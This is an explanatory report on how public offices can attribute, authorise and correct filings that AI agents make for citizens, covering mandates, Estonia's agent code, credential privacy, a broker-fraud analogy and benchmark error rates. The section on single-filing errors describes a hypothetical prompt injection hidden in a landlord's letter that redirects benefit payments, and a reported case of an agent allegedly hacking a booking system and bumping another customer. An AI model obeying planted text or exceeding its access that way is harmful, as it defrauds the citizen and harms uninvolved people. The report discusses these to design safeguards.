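# Accountability and redress when AI agents act on citizens' behalf with the state

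## Who is involved when software applies to a public office for a person

Most dealings between a person and the state run through forms. People apply for benefits, send in tax returns, report changes in their earnings and object to decisions they think are wrong. Each of these is a filing, and it goes to a public office (the agency, ministry or municipality that receives and decides on it). Citizens, meaning anyone who deals with a public office, whatever their nationality, have long had help with filings from relatives, accountants, welfare advisers and form-filling programs. Language models now give much the same help, and some systems built on them, called AI agents, also open the office's website, fill in the form and send it.

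When an AI agent makes a mistake in a filing, somebody loses money or time, and it is largely unsettled who must correct the mistake. Few courts have ruled on AI agents that file with the state, so lawyers reason by analogy from rules that legislatures and judges made for human representatives or ordinary software. These rules don't always fit. An accountant can appear at a hearing and explain what the client said, but nobody can summon or fine an AI agent, and the people behind it may work for several organisations.

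### The parties and the stages of a filing

The provider is the company that builds an agent or sells it to the citizen. An agent can have two providers, as when a small firm sells a tax assistant that runs on a larger company's model. Sometimes a business also acts as an intermediary between the citizen and the software. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, give the example of claims management companies, which pursue compensation or benefits for people in return for a share of the money and so gain from every extra claim. Some of these firms already advertise their use of AI.

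Public offices also have contractors, who build the portal, the case-handling system and, more recently, the assistant. The same company can supply both the citizen and the office. *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* (Armstrong, 2026) recommends Google's assistant Gemini to the public for renewing a driver's licence or paying taxes. Gemini is also the core of Diia.AI, the Ukrainian state's assistant (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). Any obligation Google has to a person after a mistake plausibly differs between the two cases, because Google's customer is the person in the first case and the ministry in the second.

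When an agent handles a benefit claim, the citizen usually authorises it first, ideally through a mandate, which is a recorded grant of authority. The agent then reads the rules, checks whether the citizen qualifies, collects payslips and other evidence, and completes and sends the form. Schmitz and colleagues also list monitoring deadlines, asking for news of the case and dealing with rejections among its possible tasks. The office has to settle whose statement it has received. This is a question of attribution, the legal rule that treats an act or statement as a given person's own. The office then decides the claim, sometimes by machine alone, and pays. If it later finds that it paid more than the person was entitled to, the excess is an overpayment, whoever caused the mistake, and taking the money back is called recovery. The citizen may need to complain or appeal at any point after the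 first decision.

An error can go unnoticed for a long time. If an agent submits a wrong figure for a person's earnings, the office may not notice until it compares the figure with an employer's records, and by then the agent may have sent it twenty times.

### Whose agent it is, and how far it goes alone

A citizen's agent is one the citizen chose and the state does not run. A state's agent is one a public body offers citizens for dealing with that body. Apolitical, a network for public servants, makes the same distinction by asking whether government deploys the agent or someone else deploys it to deal with government. When an office offers its own agent, it controls the data flows, can test the system before launch and is accountable for it. None of this is true of a citizen's agent. The office cannot choose the model, see the citizen's instructions, audit the reasoning or tell whether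 the citizen meant what the agent sent in their name.

Citizens who choose their own assistant can at least read its terms and switch to another. Those who use the office's assistant did not choose it and often have no contract with the company that built it, but they can argue that the office should take responsibility for its own tool.

Apolitical sees a possible middle way, in which citizens use their own software but identify themselves through a government login, and offices accept only certified agents. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic State*, had already urged governments to open their systems to agents run by companies, civil society and individuals. A certified agent of this kind would still not be the state's, because the citizen would have chosen it and the state would not run it.

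How much the software does alone also matters. When a tool only drafts, the citizen can read the text before submitting it, though some people don't. An agent that submits the form itself removes that check or reduces it to a click on a summary. Apolitical's account of autonomy separates initiative (who starts) from discretion (how far the agent goes before it checks back with a human). Portugal's automatic family allowance has high initiative and little discretion. The registration of a birth triggers an eligibility check, the state texts the family a proposed amount, and the family accepts. Estonia has run its family benefits in a similar way since 2019. Both systems use fixed rules and need no language model. An agent whose owner tells it once, in January, to report her earnings every fortnight has little initiative and more discretion, because she started it but the software determines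 the figure on each form.

### What exists in late 2026

People already ask general assistants for a lot of help with state paperwork. Schmitz and colleagues, citing research by Google, put requests for help with government at about 1% of all requests to Gemini. In that research, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) sorted about 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 and matched the non-work ones to an official survey of how Americans spend their time. The share of conversations about government services and civic duties was almost twenty times the share of time people spent on them, partly because people spend very little time on such things. Licences were the most common topic, together with taxes, fines and fees, and around half of the government conversations took place outside office hours. The data show what people asked, but not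 whether they went on to file anything or whether the filing was right.

Agents that submit applications themselves are harder to find. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in which officials or other reputable sources blamed AI for agentic flooding, a surge in filings that strains an office. In nearly all of them, people used a model to write the text and did the rest by hand. The researchers found no evidence yet of agents working through government websites on their own. Their method may miss some agents, because officials recognise AI by its prose, and a form made of short boxes looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

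Technical barriers probably also account for part of the gap. The Living Library's *RADAR* summarises a project by Peixoto, Jordan and Ramos-Maqueda, who sent agents to real government services in 166 countries and scored whether they could get far enough to file a request. According to Apolitical, AI systems were better at describing services than agents were at reaching them in every country, and the difference was no smaller in rich countries.

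Ukraine's agent is the best documented of the states' own agents. Diia.AI first issued income certificates on the Diia web portal. Since 14 May 2026 it has also worked in the Diia mobile app, where it issues residency certificates for adults and children, notifies people of traffic fines and gives them a link to pay. The ministry still described it as an open beta test at the app launch. RBC-Ukraine reported in *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* that the agent had more than 200,000 users and had issued more than 6,000 certificates by March 2026. That is roughly one certificate for every thirty users, so most people had presumably come to ask questions. The ministry counted 3 million users in the app in the first month, according to EconoTimes in *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

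These services are also easy to provide because a certificate repeats what the state's registers already hold, and the person ordering it makes no new claims about their life. That may change, as Ukraine's ministry plans for Diia to suggest payments and programmes a person is entitled to, with the first such service due by the end of 2026 (InternetUA, *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян*, 2026).

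Abu Dhabi's TAMM has a wider range. Apolitical describes it as a live system that covers more than 940 services and can, through conversation, retrieve information, query a person's own records, carry out a service or pass the person on to support. Apolitical gives no figures for use or errors, and the number of services is a poor guide to how many applications the software completes from start to finish.

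The UK government has announced more than it has launched. In August 2025, its *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* promised trials of optional, government-built agents that would fill in forms and complete applications, with a national rollout possible from late 2027 if each stage succeeds. The government then chose Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to help build and pilot an assistant, starting with advice for job seekers. The first tool to launch was GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its official launch in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. The Government Digital Service has since run a pilot on career choices for people aged 16 to 24. For March 2027 it plans "agentic answers", a faster and more conversational chat on an architecture that would let it add further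 abilities later. The app's roadmap has no dated entry for an agent that sends applications, so the national rollout from late 2027 is still an aim.

The United States is at a similar point. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) describes America.gov, a portal that opened in September 2026 with Google as technology partner. The portal draws on more than 29,000 official sources. It can tell a person when and where to claim a retirement benefit and answer questions about a letter the person uploads, but it cannot file the claim. Forms, applications and renewals are planned for 2027.

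### Why a wrong filing is worse than a wrong purchase

A public office responds to a filing by making an administrative decision, which is a ruling, under its legal powers, on what a particular person gets or must do. Granting or refusing a benefit, setting its amount, demanding money back and imposing a penalty are all administrative decisions. A general answer from an official chatbot usually is not. In most legal systems, a decision stands once the deadline for challenging it has passed, even if it was mistaken.

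That finality is one reason for due process, the procedural protection an office owes a person before or after deciding against them. The office must tell the person what it is doing (notice) and why (reasons). It must let them answer, in writing or in person (a hearing), and somebody must be able to look at the case afresh (review). Redress means correcting an error and repairing the harm it did. If an office wrongly demands 1,000 and starts deducting it from someone's benefit, cancelling the demand only corrects the error. Repairing the harm would also mean returning the deductions and covering, for example, bank charges for a rent payment that failed as a result.

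People already let agents shop for them, but the rules for shopping don't fit filings with the state well, because mistakes in a filing are harder to notice and put right. A buyer whose agent orders the wrong shoes sees the mistake when the box arrives, sends the shoes back and perhaps uses another shop next time. With a filing, the citizen typically certifies that the facts are true, and the office pays on the strength of that statement. The payment looks plausible, so the citizen may not notice a mistake. If it surfaces a year later, the citizen may have to repay money already spent or face an accusation of fraud, and can't claim from another state instead. Some purchases carry similar risks, such as insurance, where a false answer on the form can lose the buyer the cover, but the buyer could still have gone to a different insurer.

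British regulators have so far approached agents as a consumer issue. In November 2026 the four main digital regulators, which cover finance, competition, communications and data protection, wrote an open letter to companies launching personal agents such as Meta's Muse, telling them to talk to regulators early. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) welcomed the letter but argued that the rules for agents in public services should not become a subset of the rules for shopping agents, partly because redress is different in public services. Loosemore knew of no senior figure in the UK government who had published a position on citizens' agents.

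### An invented case: the averaged earnings

Suppose a benefit pays 700 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above 300, and a woman receives it all year. She works every other fortnight, so her earnings alternate between 0 and 1,200. Her agent reports her earnings for her, and each time it reports the average, 600.

| | Fortnight without work | Fortnight with work | Whole year (26 fortnights) |
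|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 0 | 1,200 | 15,600 |
| Earnings the agent reports | 600 | 600 | 15,600 |
| Benefit due | 700 | 250 | 12,350 |
| Benefit paid | 550 | 550 | 14,300 |
| Paid above (+) or below (−) what is due | −150 | +300 | +1,950 |

In a fortnight when she works, she earns 900 above the threshold, so the office should deduct half of that, 450, from her benefit and pay her 250. Because her reported earnings are 600, it deducts only 150 and pays 550. Over the year she receives 1,950 too much.

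The whole error comes from the 300 that she may earn each fortnight without losing benefit. This allowance applies to each fortnight separately, and she has no earnings to use it on in the thirteen fortnights without work. Averaging shifts part of her pay into those fortnights, so she gets to use another 300 of allowance in each one. That adds 150 to her benefit each time, or 1,950 over the thirteen fortnights. The average would have produced the right total if she had earned more than 300 in every fortnight, but never enough to reduce the benefit to nothing.

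She also loses out in every fortnight without work, when she has the least money, because the office pays her 150 less than it should. All 26 reports are false, but they add up to exactly what she earned, so checking the year's total against her employer's payroll would reveal nothing wrong.

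## How a public office can know whom an agent acts for

In the invented case of the averaged earnings, the benefit office received all 26 reports through the woman's own account. Nothing in them showed that software had worked out the figures, or that she had allowed it to. Most offices have the same problem because their websites check who owns an account and who has logged in, and the offices assume that the same person then fills in the form.

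### Proofing, authentication and delegation

Identity proofing establishes who somebody is. It usually happens once, when a person opens an account, for example by comparing their face with their passport. Authentication confirms at every login that the person using the account is the one who opened it. Delegation is a separate act in which that person authorizes somebody else, or a piece of software, to do particular things for them. SpruceID's *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident* argues that most government systems handle proofing and authentication but cannot check delegation. SpruceID sells identity systems to US states, so it has a commercial interest in the gap, but the gap is easy to demonstrate.

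Suppose a citizen wants an agent to claim a benefit for her and lets it use her own login.

1. Two years ago she opened an account with the office and proved her identity with a passport. The office knows who the account holder is.
2. Today she logs in with her password and a code from her phone, in a browser that the agent controls. The website gives the browser a session token, a long string of characters that the browser sends back with every click so that she need not log in again.
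3. The agent answers the eligibility questions, uploads her payslips and submits the claim. Each request carries the token.
4. The website finds the token valid and records the claim as hers.

When a citizen logs in and then lets an AI agent use her account, identity proofing and authentication have both worked as intended. A stronger login would not help, because a fingerprint or a passkey shows only that she was there at the start. The office still can't tell whether she asked the agent to submit a claim or only to find out if she qualified, what limits she set, or whether she has since changed her mind. The agent can do everything she can do in the account, which may include changing the bank account that the benefit goes to. To stop it, she has to log out or change her password, and the office's records will still show one person acting throughout.

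OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020 that predates AI agents, separates impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a user receives a token that nobody can distinguish from the user's own, while a delegation token has one field for the user and another for whoever is acting for them. A format for telling an office that an agent is acting for someone has therefore existed for years. There is still no agreement on who may issue such tokens for dealings with the state, what limits they can express and which offices will accept them. SpruceID judges that no government yet runs a system for authorising agents at scale.

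### What a mandate records

*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes a mandate as a relation between two identifiers that a machine can read. It records who grants the authority, who receives it, what it covers and when it expires. The person who granted it also needs a way to revoke it before then. A mandate for the woman's earnings reports might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What the office could refuse |
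|---|---|---|
| Who grants | The woman, under her personal number | Reports about anybody else |
| Who receives | Her agent, under an identifier of its own | Reports from other software |
| Scope | Reporting her earnings each fortnight | A new claim, or a change of bank account |
| Expiry | 31 December | Reports in January |
| Revocation | None so far | Anything the agent sends after she withdraws the mandate |

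The mandate would not have stopped the averaging. She authorised the agent to report her earnings, and it reported them wrongly. A narrower mandate might have helped, such as one that let the agent prepare each report but said only she could send it.

The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project on how offices can deal with agents safely, treats retrieving information, performing an action, and obtaining a person's approval or signature as separate matters. For example, permission to look up someone's tax records should not imply permission to file their return, and even if the agent may file it, the person may still have to sign.

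Revocation raises a practical problem that an expiry date does not. A citizen may withdraw a mandate after the agent has uploaded her evidence but before it sends the claim. If the office checked the mandate only when the agent logged in, the claim would still go through. SpruceID therefore asks agencies to plan for authority that ends mid-process, which in practice means checking the mandate again when the agent submits the claim.

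### Mandates for human helpers

Estonia has worked this way with human representatives for years. Every resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies use to identify that person's records. The code is not secret. It appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger cannot log in with it alone, because logging in also requires the person's identity card or phone and a PIN.

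An accountant who files a company's taxes in the Estonian tax portal logs in as herself, with rights the company has given her. The tax authority can therefore see that she is not the owner, what the owner has let her do and when her authority ends. Ilves counts more than 191 separate permissions that he can grant for tax and customs reporting alone. Company bank accounts in Estonia work the same way. One user can view the account, another can prepare payments, and only a board member can approve a payment above a set amount.

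In the Netherlands, residents can authorise someone to act for them through DigiD Machtigen, a national service built on DigiD, the login they use for public offices. In the basic procedure, a citizen requests an authorisation for a particular service, such as an income tax return, and receives a code by post. She gives the code to her helper, who activates it after logging in with his own DigiD. From then on, he chooses at login whether he is acting for himself or for her. The authorisation covers only the services she picked, for a set period, and she can withdraw it. Because the code comes by post, a stranger who requests an authorisation in her name would also have to intercept the letter.

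France's Aidants Connect is for people who can't manage online forms and go to a social worker or an advice centre for help. The state first accredits the helper's organisation. The citizen and the helper then create a mandate together, which covers chosen areas, such as housing or family benefits, and lasts from a day to a year. When the helper opens an office's website, Aidants Connect passes on the citizen's identity through FranceConnect, the state's shared login. The website receives much the same details as if the citizen had logged in, and Aidants Connect keeps the record of which helper did what. The office has to ask for that record to find out who filled in the form.

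These systems all depend on the helper having a verified identity. The accountant has a personal code, the Dutch helper has a DigiD and the French social worker has an accredited employer. An AI agent has no equivalent, so there is no identifier to enter in the mandate's field for who receives the authority. An agent also differs from a human helper in that its provider can replace the underlying model overnight, and a citizen can run several copies at once.

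### Estonia's agent code

On 17 June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a government advisory board's proposal to create digital identities for AI agents. According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), these would let software act for people, companies or organisations within set limits that others could verify and audit. An owner could limit an agent to viewing data, preparing a document or payment, or acting up to a certain sum. The government presented this as an alternative to giving an assistant access to all of the owner's rights, services and data.

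Ilves, writing in a personal capacity, describes a design then under discussion in Estonia in which a person would request a linked identity for a bot. This is a second code in the same format as the personal code but from a visibly different series, probably one starting with 9. The state would keep the code in a separate register and tie it to its owner. Mandates would then attach to the linked code as they do to an accountant's code today. Ilves says the plan includes neither rights nor legal personhood for bots, although newspapers abroad reported that Estonia would give them legal rights.

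In this design the code is what Ilves calls a digital twin of the person, who can connect one agent or many to it. He cites Taavi Kotka's point that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day and needs only one separate identity to entrust to them all. This lets the citizen change software without registering again, but it is less helpful to an office investigating a mistake. If a tax assistant and a benefits assistant act under the same code, the office can see that a machine filed for this citizen but not which company's machine it was. To find out, it would need more detail from the mandate or the agent's logs.

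Estonia had narrowed its plan by October. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, describes a draft law under which a person could register an "agent code" in a shared register, where authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. The original idea was to let both individuals and companies register agents, and to allow several for each person. Under the draft, only individuals could register, with one agent each, so an accountancy firm that wants its software to file for clients would have to wait. The government would see how this worked before going further.

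*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would amend the Public Information Act. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, presented the bill. The parliament, the Riigikogu, has to pass it before it can become law.

The Russian-language business paper Delovye Vedomosti reports in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) that the code proposed in the bill is meant to make it possible to tell whether a person or their agent performed an action, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, under control and connected to a specific person. Michal had said in June that it must be clear who is ultimately responsible. A connection to a specific person gives the office somebody to contact and, presumably, to hold to account. It does not by itself settle how responsibility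 is divided between that person and the provider whose software made the mistake, or whether the citizen is legally bound by what the agent sent.

### The security objections

The government gave other bodies 12 days to comment on the draft. Delovye Vedomosti reported in October that practitioners, state institutions and lawyers had criticised it while the ministries kept quiet. Daily Baltic reported that no ministry had approved it by the deadline and that the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

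The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state. It sent 11 pages of comments, calling the draft incomplete and contradictory and warning that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. He said the agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to those of an Estonian identity card. If its security were weaker and its owner gave it broad authority, he said, the whole system would become less secure.

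Ilves compares Estonia's personal code to an address and says it is not a lock. Estonians can print the code on invoices because a card and a PIN protect what it gives access to. An agent code in the same format would also only identify the agent, so somebody would have to build a way to authenticate it. That is harder for software than for a person, because an agent that works overnight can't wait for its owner to type a PIN. Its keys have to be stored on a computer, perhaps the provider's, where one break-in could expose the keys of thousands of agents.

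Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This addresses the fear of a new kind of legal person, but not Ansper's point. The government's argument from June is a better reply. People who want an agent to act for them today can hand over their own login, which gives it access to everything they can reach with that login. A limited mandate would be safer, even if the agent's keys were weaker than an identity card. The argument works only if mandates are narrow. A thief who stole the keys of an agent allowed to file tax returns could still claim a false refund without exceeding the mandate's scope.

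Signing may be the hardest part. If the law requires a full digital signature on a filing and an agent can't produce one, either the citizen signs each time or the office accepts something less. The Estonian Information System Authority is still working on this through a one-million-euro project that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. The project will test one complete service to find out where a person has to review, confirm or sign. The agent code covers how citizens grant authority, while the project covers how offices check it. If parliament passes the bill quickly, people may be able to register agents well before most offices have decided how to check what those agents are allowed to do.

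### American standards and the cost to privacy

The United States has no national personal code to build on, and work there has started with technical standards. In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of agents and asked for comments. The paper proposed starting with agents that organisations run inside their own systems, which is an easier case than a stranger's agent using a public website. That month another part of NIST launched a wider initiative on agent standards. SpruceID, which sent in comments, says the work on identity is still at the standards and architecture stage.

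An office could always know whom an agent was acting for, and keep a complete record, by requiring the agent to name its citizen in every request. SpruceID objects that this would turn each contact with the state into an act of surveillance. An agent makes many more requests than a person does. In one evening it might look up the rules on disability benefits, check a licence and ask about debt relief, and the citizen might not pursue any of them. If each office stored her name with each request, the combined records would show what she was worried about as well as what she applied for.

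SpruceID's alternative is selective disclosure, in which the agent carries a digital credential and reveals only the parts an office needs. SpruceID mentions one format, SD-JWT VC. Roughly, the issuer takes each fact in the credential, such as the citizen's name, her date of birth or the agent's permission to ask about housing benefit, and adds a random number to it. It runs the two through a hash function, which turns them into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse, and then signs the list of codes. When the agent contacts an office, it sends the signed list together with the facts it wants to reveal and their random numbers. The office hashes those facts with their random numbers and looks for matching codes in the list. A match shows that the issuer vouched for the facts, and the office learns nothing about the rest. Without the random numbers, an office could hash every possible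 date of birth and see which one matched.

The method suits some steps of an application better than others. An agent can leave out the applicant's name when it asks whether a person of her age and income would qualify. Once it submits the claim, the office has to know who she is so that it can check her circumstances and pay her. SpruceID itself wants each logged action to identify both the agent and the person behind it, so a filing can hardly be anonymous. Selective disclosure also does not stop offices from linking what they each receive. If the agent shows the same signed list to two offices, they can recognise it, so issuers who want to prevent this have to supply a batch of single-use credentials.

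Estonia has made nearly the opposite choice. Its registers already share one identifier for each person, so identifying an agent's owner exposes her less than in a country where offices keep separate numbers for the same person. The agent code would still add a record of which dealings with the state she left to an agent.

### When nobody checked the brokers' authority

American health insurance shows what can go wrong when an office knows who the helper and the citizen are but does not check that the citizen authorised the helper. The helpers were human insurance brokers, so the case is a close analogy for AI agents rather than a direct example. People without insurance from an employer can buy subsidised cover on HealthCare.gov, a federal website. Brokers may enrol them there, often through private websites that connect to it, and insurers pay the brokers a monthly commission for each customer.

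A broker logged in under his own identity and could find an existing customer with little more than a name, a date of birth and a state. He could then move that person to another plan, or make himself the broker on record and collect the commission. He could also sign up people who had never asked for insurance. Many of these plans cost customers nothing after the subsidy, so no bill arrived to alert them. Some found out at a pharmacy or a doctor's surgery that no longer accepted their insurance.

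The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs HealthCare.gov, received about 274,000 complaints between January and August 2024 that people had been enrolled in a plan or had their plan changed without consent. By October it had suspended 850 brokers suspected of doing this.

Victims could also end up with a tax bill. The government pays the subsidy to the insurer in advance, as a tax credit based on the customer's expected income, and the customer settles any difference in the next tax return. If a broker invented a low income, or enrolled somebody whose employer already offered cover, that person appeared to owe the government money for insurance they had not wanted. The law used to cap repayments for people on lower incomes, but Congress abolished the caps from the 2026 tax year. CMS offered to cancel the unauthorised cover or put people back in their old plan, and to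 issue a corrected copy of the tax form that reports the subsidy. This removed the debt if the victim discovered the problem and complained, but it did less for anyone who had missed treatment in the meantime.

Since June 2023, a rule had required brokers to document each customer's consent, including its scope, purpose and duration, the date, the names of both parties and a way to withdraw it. These are almost exactly the fields of a mandate. But brokers kept the documents in their own files, for CMS to request later. HealthCare.gov did not require them before accepting a change, so a dishonest broker could make one without any record of consent.

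In July 2024 CMS began checking before a broker could change an enrolment, rather than afterwards. It blocked brokers from changing the enrolment of anyone who was not already their customer, unless the customer joined a three-way call with the broker and the marketplace's call centre or made the change personally. CMS reported that plan changes involving a new broker then fell by nearly 70%. The figure does not show how many honest changes the block prevented, and three-way calls take up everyone's time. In January 2025 CMS revised its model consent form to add a section where customers confirm that their application details are correct.

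CMS could at least find the brokers, because each had an account and a licence number, and the enrolments carried that number. The agency could therefore sort complaints by broker and suspend those with many. An AI agent that works through the citizen's own login leaves no such number. If one faulty product filed thousands of wrong claims that way, the office would see what looked like the same mistake made by thousands of separate citizens.

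## How applications made by agents go wrong, singly and in bulk

In the averaged-earnings case, the agent had the woman's correct earnings but applied the wrong rule to them. Agents can also get the facts wrong, claim something the citizen did not want, or fail to file at all. The cause of a mistake affects who could have stopped it. A citizen who reads a form before sending it will probably notice an incorrect rent figure, but few people would notice a misapplied tax table.

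### What can go wrong in one filing

Misreading a rule sometimes costs very little. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on calculating American tax returns from complete data. For a taxpayer with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates directly and got $2,789 instead of the correct $2,792. The official instructions require anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to look the tax up in a table, which groups incomes into bands of $50 and gives the tax due at the middle of each band.

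Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made a more serious mistake on the form that settles health insurance subsidies. The subsidy depends on how a household's income compares with the federal poverty line, and the form uses the previous year's line. The model used $15,060 instead of $14,580, so an income of $28,125 came out at 187% of the line instead of 193%, which made the taxpayer look poorer than they were under the rules.

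Agents most easily get a fact wrong when the citizen has not supplied it. If a housing benefit form requires the monthly rent and the citizen has not mentioned it, a badly designed agent fills in a typical rent for the area instead of asking. That figure looks as plausible to the office as the true one. An agent can also leave a fact out, such as a second job whose payslips were in a folder it did not open.

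Sometimes an agent misunderstands what the citizen wants. Suppose a man asks for help with his heating bills and mentions that his back hurts in cold weather. The agent applies for a heating grant and also for a disability supplement, and describes the pain as constant. He never meant to claim the supplement. The risk is greater if a claims company working on commission instructs the agent. But an unexpectedly large claim may be correct. Schmitz and colleagues point out that by gathering all the relevant information, an agent can get people the full amount they are entitled to, as tax accountants do for their clients.

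Missing the deadline for an objection can harm a citizen as much as filing it wrongly, because the decision then normally stands. An agent might try to send an objection on the last day, but the office's website may block automated visitors. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, World Bank researchers who tested agents on government websites for RADAR, note that the user then sees only that the task did not finish, with no signal that the site blocked the agent. The citizen may assume the agent is still working on it.

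Agents also read documents that other people wrote, and language models do not reliably separate text they should act on from text they should only read. Suppose a tenant uploads a landlord's letter as proof of rent, and the letter contains a line in white type instructing any AI system to change the bank account the benefit is paid into. The tenant can't see the line, but the agent might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent uses the tenant's own login, it can make the change. If it instead had a mandate that covered only the claim, the office could refuse the change.

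Finally, an agent can harm somebody uninvolved in the filing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a user in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class. Something similar could happen where public offices ration places, such as in driving tests and nurseries. Some filings target other people directly. Schmitz and colleagues found AI-assisted surges in voter challenges in the United States, which ask officials to remove somebody else from the electoral roll. A voter who has never used an agent might discover only at the polling station that they were wrongly removed.

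### Error rates for tax returns

The best measurements of agents' errors come from tax returns, because each return has a right answer. Bock and colleagues at Column Tax, a tax software company, tested four models on 51 invented returns taken from the tests of the company's own calculation engine. The returns were fairly simple and covered only federal tax, and the models received every figure they needed, already sorted. In July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 81% of the graded lines right, but only 32% of its returns had no wrong lines.

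Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models and the rules for the 2025 tax year. The table gives the share of returns with no wrong figure.

| Model | Calculating alone | With web search | Best result after writing and correcting a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |
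| Kimi K3 | 6% | not reported | 95% |

Web search probably helped because some of the rules were new. For example, Congress raised the limit on the state and local tax deduction from $10,000 to $40,000 for 2025, and a model that relied on its memory could easily apply the old limit.

For the last column, the models translated the tax forms and instructions into a program, with a separate function for each box, instead of calculating the tax themselves. The researchers ran the program on practice returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and had the model correct the functions that gave wrong results. They then tested the program, without further changes, on the 51 returns, which the model had not seen. The comparison with the other columns is approximate, because the percentages for programs come in steps of 2.5 points and the others in steps of 2, so the two kinds of run probably did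 not count exactly the same returns.

Even so, the gap is large, and it affects who should answer for a mistake. A provider can test a program before any citizen uses it, and the program will then treat the same facts the same way every time, while a model that works out each return afresh may not. Bock and colleagues ran every test four times and found the models inconsistent between runs. When a citizen's agent gets the arithmetic of a simple return wrong in late 2026, the cause is often how the provider built the agent.

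Both of these tests supplied the correct facts, which even a correct program needs. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from a Columbia University laboratory, is closer to a real filing because the agent has to ask for some of the information. An accountant designed ten cases, a language model generated more, and an accountant reviewed all 55. The agent gets some of each taxpayer's details, a collection of official guidance, a blank return and 30 minutes. A simulated taxpayer has the remaining facts but answers only the specific questions the agent asks, so an agent that doesn't notice a fact is missing won't get it.

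DAPLab tested nine models. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of filings, the highest share of any model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest on individual key fields, at 91.9%, and reached the right final result in 81.8% of cases. Since no model got every key field right in more than 64.0% of filings, at least one in six of Fable's returns must have had the right result despite a wrong key field. An office that checked only the final amount would miss those mistakes, just as a check of the year's total would miss the averaged earnings.

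The strongest models failed mainly on a few topics. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. A provider that knew this could have its agent send such returns to a person. Access to official documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect filings by 7.3 points.

All these tests compare the models' returns with correct ones, not with what taxpayers or their accountants would have filed. They show that agents make many mistakes, but not whether citizens would make fewer on their own.

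### Error rates for benefit questions and forms

The evidence on benefits is thinner, and much of it concerns answering questions, which an agent must do before it can fill in a form. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 2,781 pages of the UK government's website into 22,066 pairs of questions and answers. They drew on posts from online forums to make the questions sound real, and gave each one an imagined asker of a particular age, income and region. They scored 11 models on whether their answers agreed with the official information. Performance varied widely, and the models wrote at length and rarely declined to answer. A citizen who gets a confident wrong answer in a chat might still check the source before applying, but loses that chance if an agent goes straight on to fill in the form.

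As of 1 September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *TaxEval* was Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which answered 80.38% of the tax questions correctly. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on it because scores had levelled off.

Nava, a company that builds digital services for government, has tested a chatbot with caseworkers who help people claim benefits. The chatbot draws only on sources that Nava's staff have vetted, and is meant to say it doesn't know when those sources don't cover a question. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions based on real clients' experiences. Seeing the chatbot's answers improved their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to American food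 assistance, cites the trial as evidence that accurate chatbots help caseworkers. A citizen using a chatbot at home is less likely than a caseworker to notice when its answers are wrong.

Nava's form-filling assistant searches an organisation's databases and completes applications for several benefit programmes, which a caseworker then reviews and submits. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026) describes a pilot with about a dozen staff in Riverside County. The assistant first lists what is missing from the application, so that the caseworker can ask for it during the conversation. It then flags each field it has filled and explains where the information came from. Nava (2026) presented the results in August, after caseworkers had used the tool with real families. The design is a sensible way to catch invented and omitted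 facts, but neither Nava's announcement nor Route Fifty's article gives an error rate, so readers cannot tell how many got past the caseworkers.

*FormGym (2025)*, a benchmark, gave agents a blank form and a person's details and tested whether they could put each answer in the right place on the page. They got almost nothing right, mainly because they put text outside the boxes. The test dates from June 2025 and used models that are now old, and misplaced text matters less on a website where software can read each box's label.

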